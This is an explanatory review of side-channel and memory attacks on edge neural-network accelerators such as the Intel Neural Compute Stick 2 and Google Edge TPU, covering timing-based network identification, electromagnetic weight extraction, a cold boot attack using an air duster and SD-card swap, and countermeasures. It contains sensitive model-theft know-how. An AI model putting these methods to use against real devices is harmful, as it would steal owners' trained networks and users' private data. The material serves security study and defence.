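# Side-channel attacks on edge machine-learning accelerators: what has been recovered from the Intel Neural Compute Stick, the Google Edge TPU and similar hardware

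## Edge accelerators, side channels and what it means to copy a network

An edge accelerator is a low-power chip that runs trained neural networks on a device, such as a camera, robot or watch, instead of in a data centre. Manufacturers use these chips because they return answers sooner than a distant server, work without a connection, and let private data, such as a hospital's scans, stay where it is. But whoever buys the device also gets the network, which is a security problem if the network was expensive to train or processes private images. Much of the problem concerns side channels, which are physical by-products of computing, such as running time, power use and electromagnetic emission, that carry information about what a chip computes.

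Cryptographers have studied side channels for more than two decades, because measurements of a device can reveal its secret key even when the cipher is mathematically sound. Attacks on neural networks use the same methods. *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), lists three things an attacker may want: the architecture, which is the order of the network's layers and the connections between them; the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training; and the user's input.

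### Two commercial devices

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 (NCS2) is a USB stick that contains a Myriad X, a vision processor from Movidius, a chip designer that Intel bought. An ordinary computer, the host, runs Intel's OpenVINO software, which loads a trained network onto the stick and passes it inputs. One run of the network on one input is an inference. At the launch in 2018, ITPro's *Intel USB-sized Neural Compute Stick 2 promises smarter edge devices* presented the stick as a prototyping tool on which developers would test an application before moving it to other hardware for production.

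Intel has since withdrawn the NCS2. Its *Product Change Notification* (2022) gives 28 February 2022 as the last date for orders and 30 June 2022 for shipments. Intel set technical support to end in June 2023 and warranty support in June 2024, and limited software support to the 2022.3.x versions of OpenVINO. A reply to The_Alchemist on Intel's forum confirms that version 2023.0 dropped every Movidius-based device, so in 2026 the NCS2 depends on old software. The camera maker Luxonis wrote in the forum thread *The future of Movidius™ Myriad™ X VPU* that Intel had discontinued the NCS2 but not the Myriad X, the chip inside it, though Luxonis planned a different chip for its own later products.

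Google's Edge TPU comes in several Coral-branded products, including a USB stick and a small single-board computer. Coral's *USB Accelerator* page gives its speed as 4 trillion operations a second at half a watt per trillion, or about two watts at full speed. The specifications of Coral's *Dev Board Mini case* list these as 8-bit integer operations. A developer therefore has to reduce a network to 8-bit numbers, so that each weight takes one of 256 values. Google's compiler then translates the network into instructions for the chip. The compiler is closed-source, so outsiders have to infer how the chip divides up and orders the work.

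The Edge TPU is a different product from the TPUs in Google's data centres, which are used on a much larger scale. The TPU 8t, which Google unveiled in April 2026 for training large models, comes in pods of 9,600 chips, according to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*.

It is unclear whether Google still makes the Edge TPU. In March 2026, Coral's *Dev Board* page still listed countries where the board was available. In June 2026, SpecPicks' price-comparison page, *USB Edge TPU ML Accelerator coprocessor for Raspberry Pi*, showed the USB stick on Amazon at $135.99. Core Electronics, an Australian retailer, marks its *Coral USB Accelerator* listing as retired and gives a replacement stock number. In a forum thread started by MuttMutt, owners write that production has stopped and that shops are selling old stock. The comments are anonymous, but the retail listings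 are consistent with them.

The Coral name now also covers a second design. The Decoder's *Google launches a tiny board that runs Gemma 3 locally* describes a new Coral Board built around a Synaptics chip that performs 1 trillion operations a second and includes an open-source accelerator, the Coral NPU. A developer's blog post, *神經處理單元之編譯器探討（１）* (Tung, 2026), notes that the board was on sale by November 2026. *Synaptics and Google Partner on Open, Low-Power Endpoint AI* (Nass, 2025) reports that Google's stated motive was to move away from proprietary compilers that differ from chip to chip. Findings about the Edge TPU cannot be assumed to apply to this board without new measurements.

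### Layers, weights and one small convolution

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines a layer as a linear operation followed by a fixed non-linear one, the activation function. The linear operation multiplies the layer's inputs by weights and adds constants called biases. A layer therefore turns its input *a* into *g*(*Aa* + *B*), where *A* holds the weights, *B* holds the biases, and *g* is the activation function. A common choice for *g* is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

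In a fully connected layer, every input has a weight for every output. A convolution uses fewer weights because it slides a small grid of them, called the kernel or filter, across the input and applies the same weights at every position. For example, if the input is a 3×3 image with the rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 1), and the kernel is 2×2 with the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 2), the kernel first covers 1, 2, 0 and 1 at the top left. The result there is 1·1 + 2·0 + 0·(−1) + 1·2 = 3. One step to the right, the same calculation gives 7. The two lower positions give −2 and 3, so the output is a 2×2 grid with the rows (3, 7) and (−2, 3). ReLU then turns the −2 into 0. This layer has four weights, while a fully connected layer from nine inputs to four outputs would have 36.

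Layer hyperparameters are the settings that fix the form of this calculation: the kernel's size, the number of filters, the activation function and the stride, which is the number of steps the kernel moves at a time. They also fix how much work the chip has to do. For a stride of 1, an input of height *i*<sub>h</sub> and width *i*<sub>w</sub>, and a kernel of height *k*<sub>h</sub> and width *k*<sub>w</sub>, the kernel takes

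*C* = (*i*<sub>w</sub> − *k*<sub>w</sub> + 1) · (*i*<sub>h</sub> − *k*<sub>h</sub> + 1)

positions, and the layer needs *M* = *k*<sub>h</sub> · *k*<sub>w</sub> · *C* multiplications. In the example *C* is 4 and *M* is 16. With a stride of 2 only the top-left position would fit, and four multiplications would do.

### How the computation shows outside the chip

Hyperparameters affect running time because they determine the amount of computation. Horváth and colleagues tested this on a Xilinx board with a 224×224 image and two kernels of four weights each, one 1×4 and one 2×2. By the formula above, the first needs 198,016 multiplications and the second 198,916, a difference of less than half a per cent. The two traces (recordings of the electromagnetic signal during the computation) looked almost the same, but their timing differed slightly. The survey also compared a 3×4 with a 4×3 kernel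 on a 28×28 image. Both kernels have 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications, yet their traces were still distinguishable. An attacker who has reference recordings for comparison can therefore learn more from running time and signal shape than the number of operations.

A chip's power use depends on the numbers it processes as well as the operations it performs, because transistors draw most of their current when they switch. A simple microcontroller resets the wires of its data bus to zero before each instruction. Loading a value then raises one wire for each 1 in the value's binary form, so 7 (00000111) raises three wires and 8 (00001000) raises one. Engineers call this count the Hamming weight. On other chips, a new value overwrites an old one, and the number of bits that change predicts power use better than the Hamming weight does. The same currents produce electromagnetic emissions,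 which an antenna close to the chip can pick up without any connection to the power supply.

An attacker who inspects one or a few traces of such a signal may see where one layer ends and the next begins. Correlation analysis recovers individual weights. The attacker guesses values for a weight, predicts the signal each guess would cause for many known inputs, and keeps the guess whose predictions best fit the traces.

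### Four grades of copy

Claims to have "stolen" a network can mean different things. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish four goals, the strictest of which is exact extraction, where the copy has the same architecture and weights as the original. Exact extraction is impossible from inputs and outputs alone, because many different networks behave identically. For example, a ReLU neuron with no bias, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 has the same effect as one with weights of 4 and 1.5, because the product is 6 in both cases. Swapping the order of neurons within a layer also leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

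Functionally equivalent extraction requires only that the copy give the same output as the original for every possible input. Fidelity extraction requires the two to agree on a particular kind of input, such as the photographs the network normally processes. Jagielski and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of inputs to which both networks assign the same label, right or wrong. Task accuracy extraction, the easiest goal, requires the copy to be right about as often as the original. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses the same scheme but omits exact extraction.

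A copy can be as accurate as the original network but have low fidelity, meaning that the two often give different answers. If each labels 90 of 100 images correctly but they make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 20. This may not matter to a thief who wants a working product, but it matters to someone building adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer. An example that works on the copy is more likely to work on the original if the two make the same mistakes.

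Side channels matter most for the higher grades. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width 3*k* need on the order of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> queries to extract with functional equivalence, where *p* is the number of values an input can take. For 8-bit pixels and a layer 30 neurons wide, that is 256<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, queries. This is a worst case and ordinary networks may be easier, but training a substitute on the victim's answers also has limits. *Beyond Slow Signs* cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and the hyperparameters, yet the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity. So an attack that recovers only the architecture has not recovered the network's behaviour. The proof applies only to attackers who are limited to queries, so exact extraction is still possible in principle for an attacker who measures the chip or reads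 its memory.

### What the attacker can reach

The weakest attacker can only send queries, see the answers and perhaps time them. Physical access allows much more, and Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, group physical attacks by how intrusive they are. Measuring power or emissions requires proximity. Probing the circuit board gives access to memory chips and the wires between components, which is enough to record an unencrypted network as it loads. Invasive attacks open the chip itself, usually with expensive equipment, and often destroy the device. Isakov and colleagues had found no cold boot attack on an accelerator (one that reads the contents of a cooled memory chip after a restart), but they expected such attacks to work.

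A third kind of access is the ability to run other networks on the same device or an identical one. This lets the attacker record templates, which are reference measurements of known networks, and compare the victim's measurements with them. Horváth and colleagues assume access to an identical device for all the attacks they survey. This assumption is modest for a USB stick that anyone can buy, but stronger for a locked product that accepts only its maker's software, unless the attacker can buy the same chip separately.

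According to the same survey, an attacker must know the inputs and the architecture to extract weights, so a paper on weight extraction either recovers the architecture first or assumes it is known.

### CSI NN, and why parallel chips are harder

In *CSI NN* (2019), the field's starting point, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues attacked neural networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, which is common in wearables and surveillance cameras. They opened the chip's package, placed an electromagnetic probe near the circuit and fed in known random inputs. They had no training data and assumed no knowledge of the architecture.

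Activation functions could be identified by their running time. ReLU took 6 microseconds on average, softmax 814, tanh 185 and sigmoid 189. Tanh and sigmoid had similar averages, but their minimum times were 52 and 152 microseconds. These times are specific to one implementation, so an attacker needs a timing profile of the target's code on the same kind of chip. *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, a later book chapter by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, lists tanh as clearly slower than sigmoid, with a higher minimum as well.

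The attackers recovered the weights by correlation analysis. *SCA Strikes Back*, a short retelling by the team (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues), reports that each weight took around 200 traces. Small errors did little harm; in one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. The attackers counted the neurons from visible repetitions in the trace and used correlation with the inputs to identify which belonged to the first layer. Once a layer was known, the attackers could calculate the inputs to the next and repeat the procedure.

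The copy of a small fully connected network had an accuracy of 0.6087, against 0.6090 for the original. For a convolutional network that sorts small colour images into ten classes, the copy's accuracy was 0.7811, against 0.7847. The relative accuracy drop, the loss divided by the original's accuracy, is 0.05% for the first network and 0.46% for the second. Jagielski and colleagues class the attack as functionally equivalent extraction. This is slightly generous, because the second copy, though very close, classifies at least 0.36% of the test images differently from the original. But the conditions were favourable, since the devices had no countermeasures and signals at the start and stop of the computation helped to align the traces. Batina and colleagues maintain that better antennas would make it unnecessary to open the chip, but they did not test this.

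The microcontrollers also ran the neurons one after another, so each multiplication appeared at a separate time in the trace. An accelerator runs many operations at once. Even at a billion clock ticks a second, the Edge TPU's 4 trillion operations a second would mean 4,000 per tick, and a probe records many of them as one sum. If 1,000 multipliers contribute equally and independently, the signal from any one of them has a correlation of only about 0.03 with the total, before any noise, and the number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly a thousandfold. Recovering the architecture is less affected, but Horváth and colleagues note that simply counting the layers in a trace often fails on graphics processors and on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. In the survey's simulations, networks with more layers were also more sensitive to errors in the recovered weights.

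Parallel hardware does not guarantee safety. Dubey and colleagues, whose work the book chapter summarises, recovered weights from a parallel accelerator on an FPGA with only 200 measurements, although the network was binarised, meaning that its weights take just two values. Every power or electromagnetic attack in Horváth and colleagues' table targets an FPGA, a graphics processor or a general-purpose processor. FPGAs are convenient for research because the experimenter can often choose or inspect the design. The Myriad X and the Edge TPU are closed chips, so an attacker must also work out how they arrange their computation.

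## Identifying a network on the Neural Compute Stick 2 by its running time

Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *Time to Leak*, used running time to identify networks on the NCS2. Their attacker suspects that a victim's stick runs one of nine public image-recognition networks. The attacker buys a stick, times all nine on it, and compares a timing from the victim's stick with these reference timings. Because the attacker measures only how long an inference takes, they don't need to know how the Myriad X arranges its computation, open a device or attach a probe.

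### Matching one timing to nine networks

The nine networks were five ResNets and four VGGs, two widely used families of image classifiers. The number in a name such as ResNet101 or VGG16 shows how many layers have weights. Won and colleagues timed 100 inferences of each network on their own stick and used the timings as that network's template.

They then fitted a kernel density estimate to each template. This standard statistical method places a small bump at every recorded timing and averages the bumps into a smooth curve, which is high where many timings lie close together. For network *m* with recorded timings *t*<sub>m,1</sub> to *t*<sub>m,n</sub>, the height of the curve at time *t* is

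*f*<sub>m</sub>(*t*) = (1/*nh*) · Σ<sub>i</sub> *K*((*t* − *t*<sub>m,i</sub>)/*h*)

Here *n* is 100, *K* is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and *h* is its width. Statisticians call *K* a kernel too, but it has nothing to do with the kernel of a convolution. Given one timing *t* from the victim's stick, the attacker chooses the network whose curve is highest at that point:

*m̂* = arg max<sub>m</sub> *f*<sub>m</sub>(*t*)

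With several timings, the attacker multiplies the heights for each network and chooses the largest product:

*m̂* = arg max<sub>m</sub> Π<sub>j</sub> *f*<sub>m</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>)

In an invented example, network A took 20.0, 20.1 and 20.3 milliseconds on the attacker's stick, network B took 21.0, 21.2 and 21.3, and the attacker uses bell-shaped bumps with *h* = 0.2. The victim's stick takes 20.4 milliseconds. A's curve has a height of about 0.89 there and B's about 0.0076, so A is the better match by a factor of 117. A second timing of 20.6 milliseconds favours A by a factor of only 2.6. Together the two timings favour A by a factor of about 300.

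Won and colleagues tested their templates on two other sticks. A single timing was enough to identify the right network in 97 to 100% of cases, depending on the network and the stick, compared with 11% for guessing. The rate was lowest for ResNet101 on device 2. More timings would correct such errors if they came from random variation, but not if a stick were consistently slow, because every timing would then be off in the same direction.

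### Why depth shows and the stick hardly matters

Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so a chip has to compute the layers in order, and their times add up. Parallel hardware shortens the time for each layer but doesn't remove this constraint. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) found that running time on an Intel Xeon server processor rose roughly in line with the number of layers, including in networks like the ResNets, whose connections skip over some layers. In a convolution with several input channels and filters, the chip repeats the multiplications counted in the previous section for every pair of channel and filter. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 filters of size 3×3 and a 32×32 output needs about 37.7 million multiplications.

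Won and colleagues found negligible differences in running time between sticks, which is plausible. All NCS2 sticks contain the same chip design, so an inference with the same compiled network at the same clock rate should take about the same number of clock ticks on each. Manufacturing differences tend to affect the strength of a chip's power signal more than its number of ticks. If one stick's clock ran 0.01% fast, a 20-millisecond inference would finish only 2 microseconds early. However, the experiment covered only three sticks, and a timing taken on the host also includes the USB transfer and the host's software. An attacker whose host or OpenVINO version differs from the victim's may need new templates.

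Running time also depends on the size of the input. Duddu and colleagues ran the same VGG architecture in 0.44 seconds on 28×28 greyscale images and in 0.64 seconds on 32×32 colour images. A set of templates is therefore specific to one input size, which the attacker has to know.

### A network that is not on the list

Suppose the victim's stick in the invented example runs network C, which takes 22.5 milliseconds and which the attacker has never timed. At 22.5 milliseconds, A's curve is practically zero and B's is higher, at about 0.00000001, so the method returns B. It cannot return "neither" because it only compares the networks on the list.

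The attacker could set a minimum height and reject any timing at which no curve reaches it. That would reject C, but not a network D that takes 21.1 milliseconds, because B's curve has a height of about 1.58 there, higher than A's was when the method identified A correctly. So a confident match on running time is no evidence that the network is on the list.

Different networks are likely to have similar running times in practice, because running time depends on width as well as depth. In the Xeon measurements by Duddu and colleagues, a standard VGG16 took 0.60 seconds and a standard VGG19 took 0.76 seconds. But a VGG16 with more weights took 0.86 seconds, longer than the standard VGG19, and a VGG19 with fewer weights took 0.55 seconds, less than the standard VGG16. These results suggest that a developer who widens or trims a public network could give it the same running time as another, although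 a Xeon is a different kind of processor and an accelerator may handle width more efficiently.

The success rates of 97 to 100% therefore apply only when the victim runs one of the nine networks. Won and colleagues did not measure how often the attack would mistake an unlisted network for a listed one. A longer list would cover more networks, but more of those would have similar running times, so the success rate would probably fall. An attack on the Edge TPU, described in a later section, avoids a fixed list by building its templates during the attack.

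### Identification and extraction

Won and colleagues class their attack as task accuracy extraction, the easiest of the four grades of copying, but they tested only whether they could identify which of nine networks was running. They did not build a copy or measure its accuracy. Correctly identifying one of nine equally likely networks provides about 3.2 bits of information, while a VGG16 has 138 million weights. The paper relies on techniques from other work, including that of Duddu and colleagues, to recover anything beyond the network's name.

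Duddu and colleagues built copies of networks. They timed 100 networks of different depths and fitted statistical models that predict depth from running time. Their best model, a random forest, had a mean squared error of 3.77, which corresponds to a typical error of about two layers. For three small VGG-like networks that sort images into ten classes, it predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8 layers, and the true depths were 9, 11 and 13. Duddu and colleagues count all three predictions as correct because they always rounded up. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 layers instead of 11 for the second network.

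They next fixed the depth and let a search program try 50 architectures, training each to imitate the victim's answers. The results were close to the originals in accuracy:

| True depth | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 88.03% | 86.06% | 2.2% |
| 11 | 89.26% | 85.65% | 4.0% |
| 13 | 90.19% | 85.30% | 5.4% |

These results are reasonable evidence that the attack can copy a network's accuracy on its task, but not that it recovers the architecture. The copy of the 9-layer network had 535,114 weights, against 309,290 in the original. The search considered only layers with 32, 64 or 128 filters, so it could not have found either of the two deeper originals, which contained layers with 256. Duddu and colleagues give no results for a search with the wrong depth, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed. Most of the copies' accuracy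 may have come from training on the original network's outputs.

The attack also requires more than a timing measurement. Duddu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what kind of data the victim used to train the network and can reconstruct suitable training examples. Their experiments used a public set of 50,000 training images. They expected the method to carry over to accelerators but tested it only on the Xeon. Neither paper describes timing a network on an NCS2 and then producing a working copy of it.

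Identifying the network can still be useful to an attacker, because many products use public architectures. A company that builds a camera may retrain a published ResNet on its own images instead of designing a network. An attacker who learns that the camera runs ResNet50 can look up the order of the layers and their hyperparameters in the published description, and can then begin a weight-extraction attack, which normally requires the architecture. If the company kept some of the published weights unchanged, the attacker can download those too. The list of nine networks is less useful the further a product departs from a public design, and is of little use against a custom one.

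### Random delay and dummy operations

Won and colleagues suggest two countermeasures, a random delay and dummy operations, which are calculations whose results the chip discards. A random delay makes the running time vary, so a single timing is no longer enough to identify the network. A fixed delay would achieve little, because an attacker who discovers it can add it to every template.

Cryptographers have known for three decades that an attacker can compensate for random delays by taking more measurements. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* points out that the number needed grows roughly with the square of the noise. In his example, 1,000 timings break a system whose running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises this to about 10 million timings, but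 the delay must then average several seconds.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much a random delay would hinder an attack on a stick. Suppose an inference takes 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds, and one timing is enough to identify the network. A random delay with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds would mean the attacker needs about 10,000 timings. If the delay averages 30 milliseconds, each inference takes 50 milliseconds, so collecting the timings takes a little over eight minutes. The device also runs at less than half its former speed. Random delay is more useful against an attacker who can make only a few queries, for example because a service limits them, than against one who holds the device.

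*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) adds random delays to individual activation functions, which CSI NN had identified by their running time. With the delays, the timing patterns of three functions were no longer distinguishable over 2,000 random inputs. The strength of the protection is hard to judge because the published variance of the delay is probably wrong. It implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 milliseconds around a mean of 0.6 milliseconds, and a normal distribution with those values would often produce negative delays.

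Dummy operations can work better if they bring every network up to the same total time, because the attacker then learns nothing from the total, however many timings they take. This makes every network as slow as the slowest. On the Xeon, a standard VGG16 would need about 28% more time to match a VGG19. Duddu and colleagues warn that such delays may be unacceptable in applications with strict time limits. Waiting idly until a fixed time would use less energy than running dummy operations, but Kocher notes that a change in power consumption may reveal when the real work ends.

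If the host waits before passing on an answer, someone who sends queries to the product sees only the delayed response, but someone who monitors the USB cable can still time the stick's own reply. To stop both, the stick itself has to add the delay or do the dummy work.

### Later timing attacks

Most later attacks combine running time with another signal, or use more detailed timing than the total for one inference. *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, uses power and timing together on NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design, and *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines timing with electromagnetic emissions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), describes two cache and timing attacks in detail, both on general-purpose processors. In one, Cache Telepathy, the attacker runs a program on the victim's processor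 and uses memory access times to follow individual matrix multiplications. This reduced the possible architectures for a VGG16 from 5.4 trillion to 16. The attacker did not need the victim's network on a list, because the measurements gave the dimensions of each layer, whereas an NCS2 attacker who records only the total time has one number for the whole network.

Timing may reveal more on accelerators that skip multiplications by zero, because their running time depends on the values in the network and its input as well as on the architecture. According to *NeuroPlug* (2024), an attack called HuffDuff works out filter dimensions from the time differences that arise because a convolution performs fewer multiplications at the edge of an image. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) used skipped multiplications to predict which class a network would assign to an input. Unlike the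 attack on the NCS2, it targeted the user's data.

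## Taking the network from the host's memory or the USB cable

Before an NCS2 can run a network, the host has to read the network's files, decrypt them if necessary and send the result over USB, so an attacker can look for the network in the host's memory or on the cable. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), who also carried out the timing attack, cooled the memory of a Raspberry Pi, restarted the Pi with their own software and read out the architecture and nearly all the weights. Treff (2021) recorded the USB traffic instead, in a master's thesis at the University of Lübeck, *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*. Both attacks yield far more than the name of a network, and neither exploits a weakness in the Myriad X.

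### Why encrypting the files does not help

OpenVINO stores a converted network in two files. An XML file describes the layers and their connections, and a binary file holds the weights in order from the first layer to the last. Won and colleagues assume that the victim has encrypted both files, encrypted the SD card that holds them and protected the Raspberry Pi with a password.

Intel advised developers in its 2021 documentation to encrypt a network when moving it between devices and to decrypt it just before loading. OpenVINO can't process an encrypted network, so the host's memory must contain a decrypted copy. According to Treff, OpenVINO had no option for loading an encrypted network onto the stick.

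The password stops an attacker from reading the memory while the Pi is running. The attacker can bypass it by switching the Pi off and starting it from another SD card, but at normal temperatures the memory loses its contents in the process. A cold boot attack slows that loss by cooling the memory.

### How memory outlasts its power supply

A computer's main memory is usually DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to renew it many times a second. When the power goes off, the renewal stops and the bits decay gradually, more slowly in the cold. Engineers call this persistence data remanence. In 2008 Halderman and colleagues used it to recover encryption keys from laptops whose memory they had cooled to about −50 °C.

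An attacker can move a laptop's memory module to another computer and read it there, but the Raspberry Pi Model B+ has its memory stacked on top of the processor, so the attacker has to restart the Pi and read the memory on the board itself. Won and Bhasin, in *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible*, examined how this board starts. It first runs code from permanent memory, then loads more software from the SD card. Starting up overwrites one of the processor's caches but leaves the main memory untouched. An attacker who cools the chip with an air duster, swaps the SD card and restarts the Pi can therefore run a program that copies out whatever data survived. Copying all 512 MB took 246 seconds, but the chip had to stay cold only during the swap.

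Recovery depends heavily on temperature. Won and colleagues recovered 99.96% of the memory at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. Random bits would match about half the memory, so 62% is little better than chance. Recovery also falls the longer the chip is without power. At −20 °C, Won and Bhasin recovered 99% after one second but only 85.5% after ten. The air duster reached −30 °C at best, and the chip warmed up quickly in a laboratory at 24 °C, so the attacker has little margin in either temperature or time.

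Repeating the attack does little to reduce the errors. Won and colleagues ran it five times at −30 °C and took a majority vote on each bit, but the error rate stayed at about 0.04%. The errors mostly recurred in the same positions, probably because certain memory cells lose their charge faster than others.

*DeepFreeze* calls the Pi's main memory SRAM, which is almost certainly a slip. Won and Bhasin list it as SDRAM, a type of DRAM. SRAM holds each bit in a small switching circuit, and processors use it for their caches. If the main memory of the Model B+ had been SRAM, the attack could not have worked with an air duster, because cooling does very little to preserve data in SRAM. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes a test on the caches of a Raspberry Pi 4, where about half the bits were wrong after a power cut of a few milliseconds at −40 °C. Chance would give the same result, so no data had survived.

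### Repairing the text and the weights

The XML file is easy to repair because it uses a small vocabulary and every opening tag needs a closing tag, so a syntax checker and a dictionary can find and correct single-bit errors. *Exploring Low Complexity Embedded Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Chatterjee, 2021), a master's thesis that covers the same experiments, shows a sample with simulated errors in which "version" has become "wers)on". In the computer's character code, *v* and *w* differ by one bit, as do *i* and the closing bracket.

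A dictionary would not catch a wrong digit, but checking the numbers in the file against one another can. Treff prints the entry for a convolution with 64 filters, 32 input channels and 5×5 kernels, whose weights take two bytes each. Its listed size is 102,400 bytes, which is 64 · 32 · 5 · 5 · 2. If one flipped bit changed the 32 to 22, the product would be 70,400, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

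The weights cannot be checked this way, since almost any number could be a weight. Won and colleagues used the repaired XML file to calculate how many weights to expect. They then searched the memory for a run of that many numbers, mostly between −5 and 5, that did not form valid text. This located the weights but did not show which of them were wrong.

How much harm an error does depends on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a number *e*, and 23 mantissa bits that form a number *m*. Its value is normally

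(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> · 2<sup>*e* − 127</sup> · (1 + *m*/2<sup>23</sup>)

The exponent sets the scale of the number, and the mantissa sets its digits. Flipping a mantissa bit changes the size of a weight by at most half, and usually by much less, but flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by at least 2, and in the extreme case by about 10<sup>38</sup>.

Won and colleagues treated any weight outside the range from −5 to 5 as damaged and halved it until it fell inside. They also doubled any weight smaller than 0.00001 in size until it exceeded that. The table shows what this rule does to a weight of 0.75 after a single flip.

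| Flipped bit | Damaged weight | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 3.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 4.1 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 0.0000114 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.75000006 | 0.75000006 |

The rule removes absurd values, which could ruin the network's output, but it doesn't restore the original weight in any of these cases. It also misses some exponent errors, such as the change from 0.75 to 0.1875.

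The memory tends to decay in a direction that helps the attacker. In the tests on the Pi, a 1 turned into a 0 about 30 times as often as the reverse. A weight with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so only the rarer flip, from 0 to 1, can make it enormous. The more common flip shrinks a weight when it occurs in the exponent, and a network usually tolerates a few weights that are too small better than a few that are huge.

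### The copy at −30 °C

Won and colleagues tested the attack on six small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They recovered the architecture in all 100 attempts on each network and report errors in 0.04% of the weights. The relative drop in accuracy was at most 0.005, so the copy of a network with 80% accuracy would score at least 79.6%. Some copies scored slightly higher than the originals.

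The 100 attempts were probably simulations, not 100 separate freezings. Chatterjee labels a similar set of results "100 corruption iterations", which suggests that a program inserted the errors. Simulation is a reasonable way to study how errors affect accuracy, but the conclusion then depends on the error rate, and the published error rates differ.

*DeepFreeze* puts the probability of a 1 turning into a 0 at 0.00027%, and of the reverse at 0.000009%. Even if all 32 bits of every weight were 1s, these rates would damage only about 0.009% of the weights (32 × 0.00027%), less than a quarter of the reported 0.04%. The 0.04% also equals the share of the memory lost at −30 °C. If it refers to bits, and the errors are spread evenly, about 1.3% of the weights would be wrong.

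Won and Bhasin got the low error rates when they filled memory with a single repeated value. After the attack, 11,373 of 4.17 billion bits were wrong when about 497 MB of memory held 1s, and 375 were wrong when it held 0s. When they stored a picture of the Mona Lisa instead, the best result at −30 °C had 3,371 wrong bits out of 1,195,360, or 0.28%. This is about a thousand times the rate for the 1s, and at that rate roughly 9% of a network's weights would contain an error.

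Won and colleagues report the effect on accuracy only for the two low flip rates. The accuracy drop of 0.005 is therefore credible for a very clean copy of the memory but may be too small for a typical one. Bit flips interfere less with recovering the architecture because the XML file is short and can be repaired.

The air duster and SD card used in the attack cost less than $10 together, while Won and colleagues estimate that the equipment for electromagnetic attacks like CSI NN costs $10,000 to $100,000. The device must be running with the network loaded, and it must be able to boot from a medium that the attacker controls.

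### How closely the copy behaves like the original

Won and colleagues describe their result as high-fidelity extraction. To test it, they made adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. For an image *x* and an error function *L*, the altered image is

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*)

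where *ε* is the size of the shift. They used values of 0.01 and 0.1 on LeNet-5, one of the six networks. On average, 97.66% of the adversarial examples worked on both the original and the copy.

They report this as transfer from the original to the copy, whereas a real attacker would make the examples on the stolen copy and use them against the victim. The rate is probably similar in both directions because the networks are so similar, but the paper gives only the first. The figure also differs from fidelity as Jagielski and colleagues measure it, which is agreement on ordinary inputs.

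The evidence on the weights themselves is harder to interpret. Won and colleagues score each layer by dividing the size of the difference between the copied and original weights by the size of the original weights. Identical layers would score 0, and a score of 1 means that the difference is as large as the original weights. They report scores close to 1 at the low error rates, which does not fit a copy with hardly any damaged weights. They nevertheless interpret the scores as a sign of minor impact, so the definition or the numbers may be wrong.

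The copy was much less useful for recovering the victim's training data. Won and colleagues used it for model inversion, which generates inputs that a network strongly associates with a class, and then classified the results with the original network. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.87, depending on where the errors were, with an average relative drop of 0.47.

### Repairing a badly damaged network

A less careful freeze leaves more errors. Won and colleagues simulated this case using error rates they attribute to Halderman and colleagues, in which 1% of 1s become 0s and 0.1% of 0s become 1s. If half the bits in a weight are 1s, about one weight in six then contains an error. Accuracy fell by up to 70% of its original value, which would reduce an accuracy of 80% to 24%.

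These rates are a pessimistic reading of the older work. Won and Bhasin list error rates between 0.000036% and 0.18% for four of its cooled computers. Two of the four had lower rates than the 0.00036% they give for the Pi, although those two were also colder. This undercuts the claim in both papers that the attack on the Pi was orders of magnitude more accurate than earlier ones. The simulated rates are still a rough guide to the errors when memory is poorly cooled, since the Pi lost 1% of its memory at −20 °C.

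To repair the damage, Won and colleagues used knowledge distillation, a method for training one network to imitate another. The attacker first sets all implausible weights to zero, then feeds the same images to the victim's network and the damaged copy, and adjusts the copy until its outputs resemble those of the victim's network.

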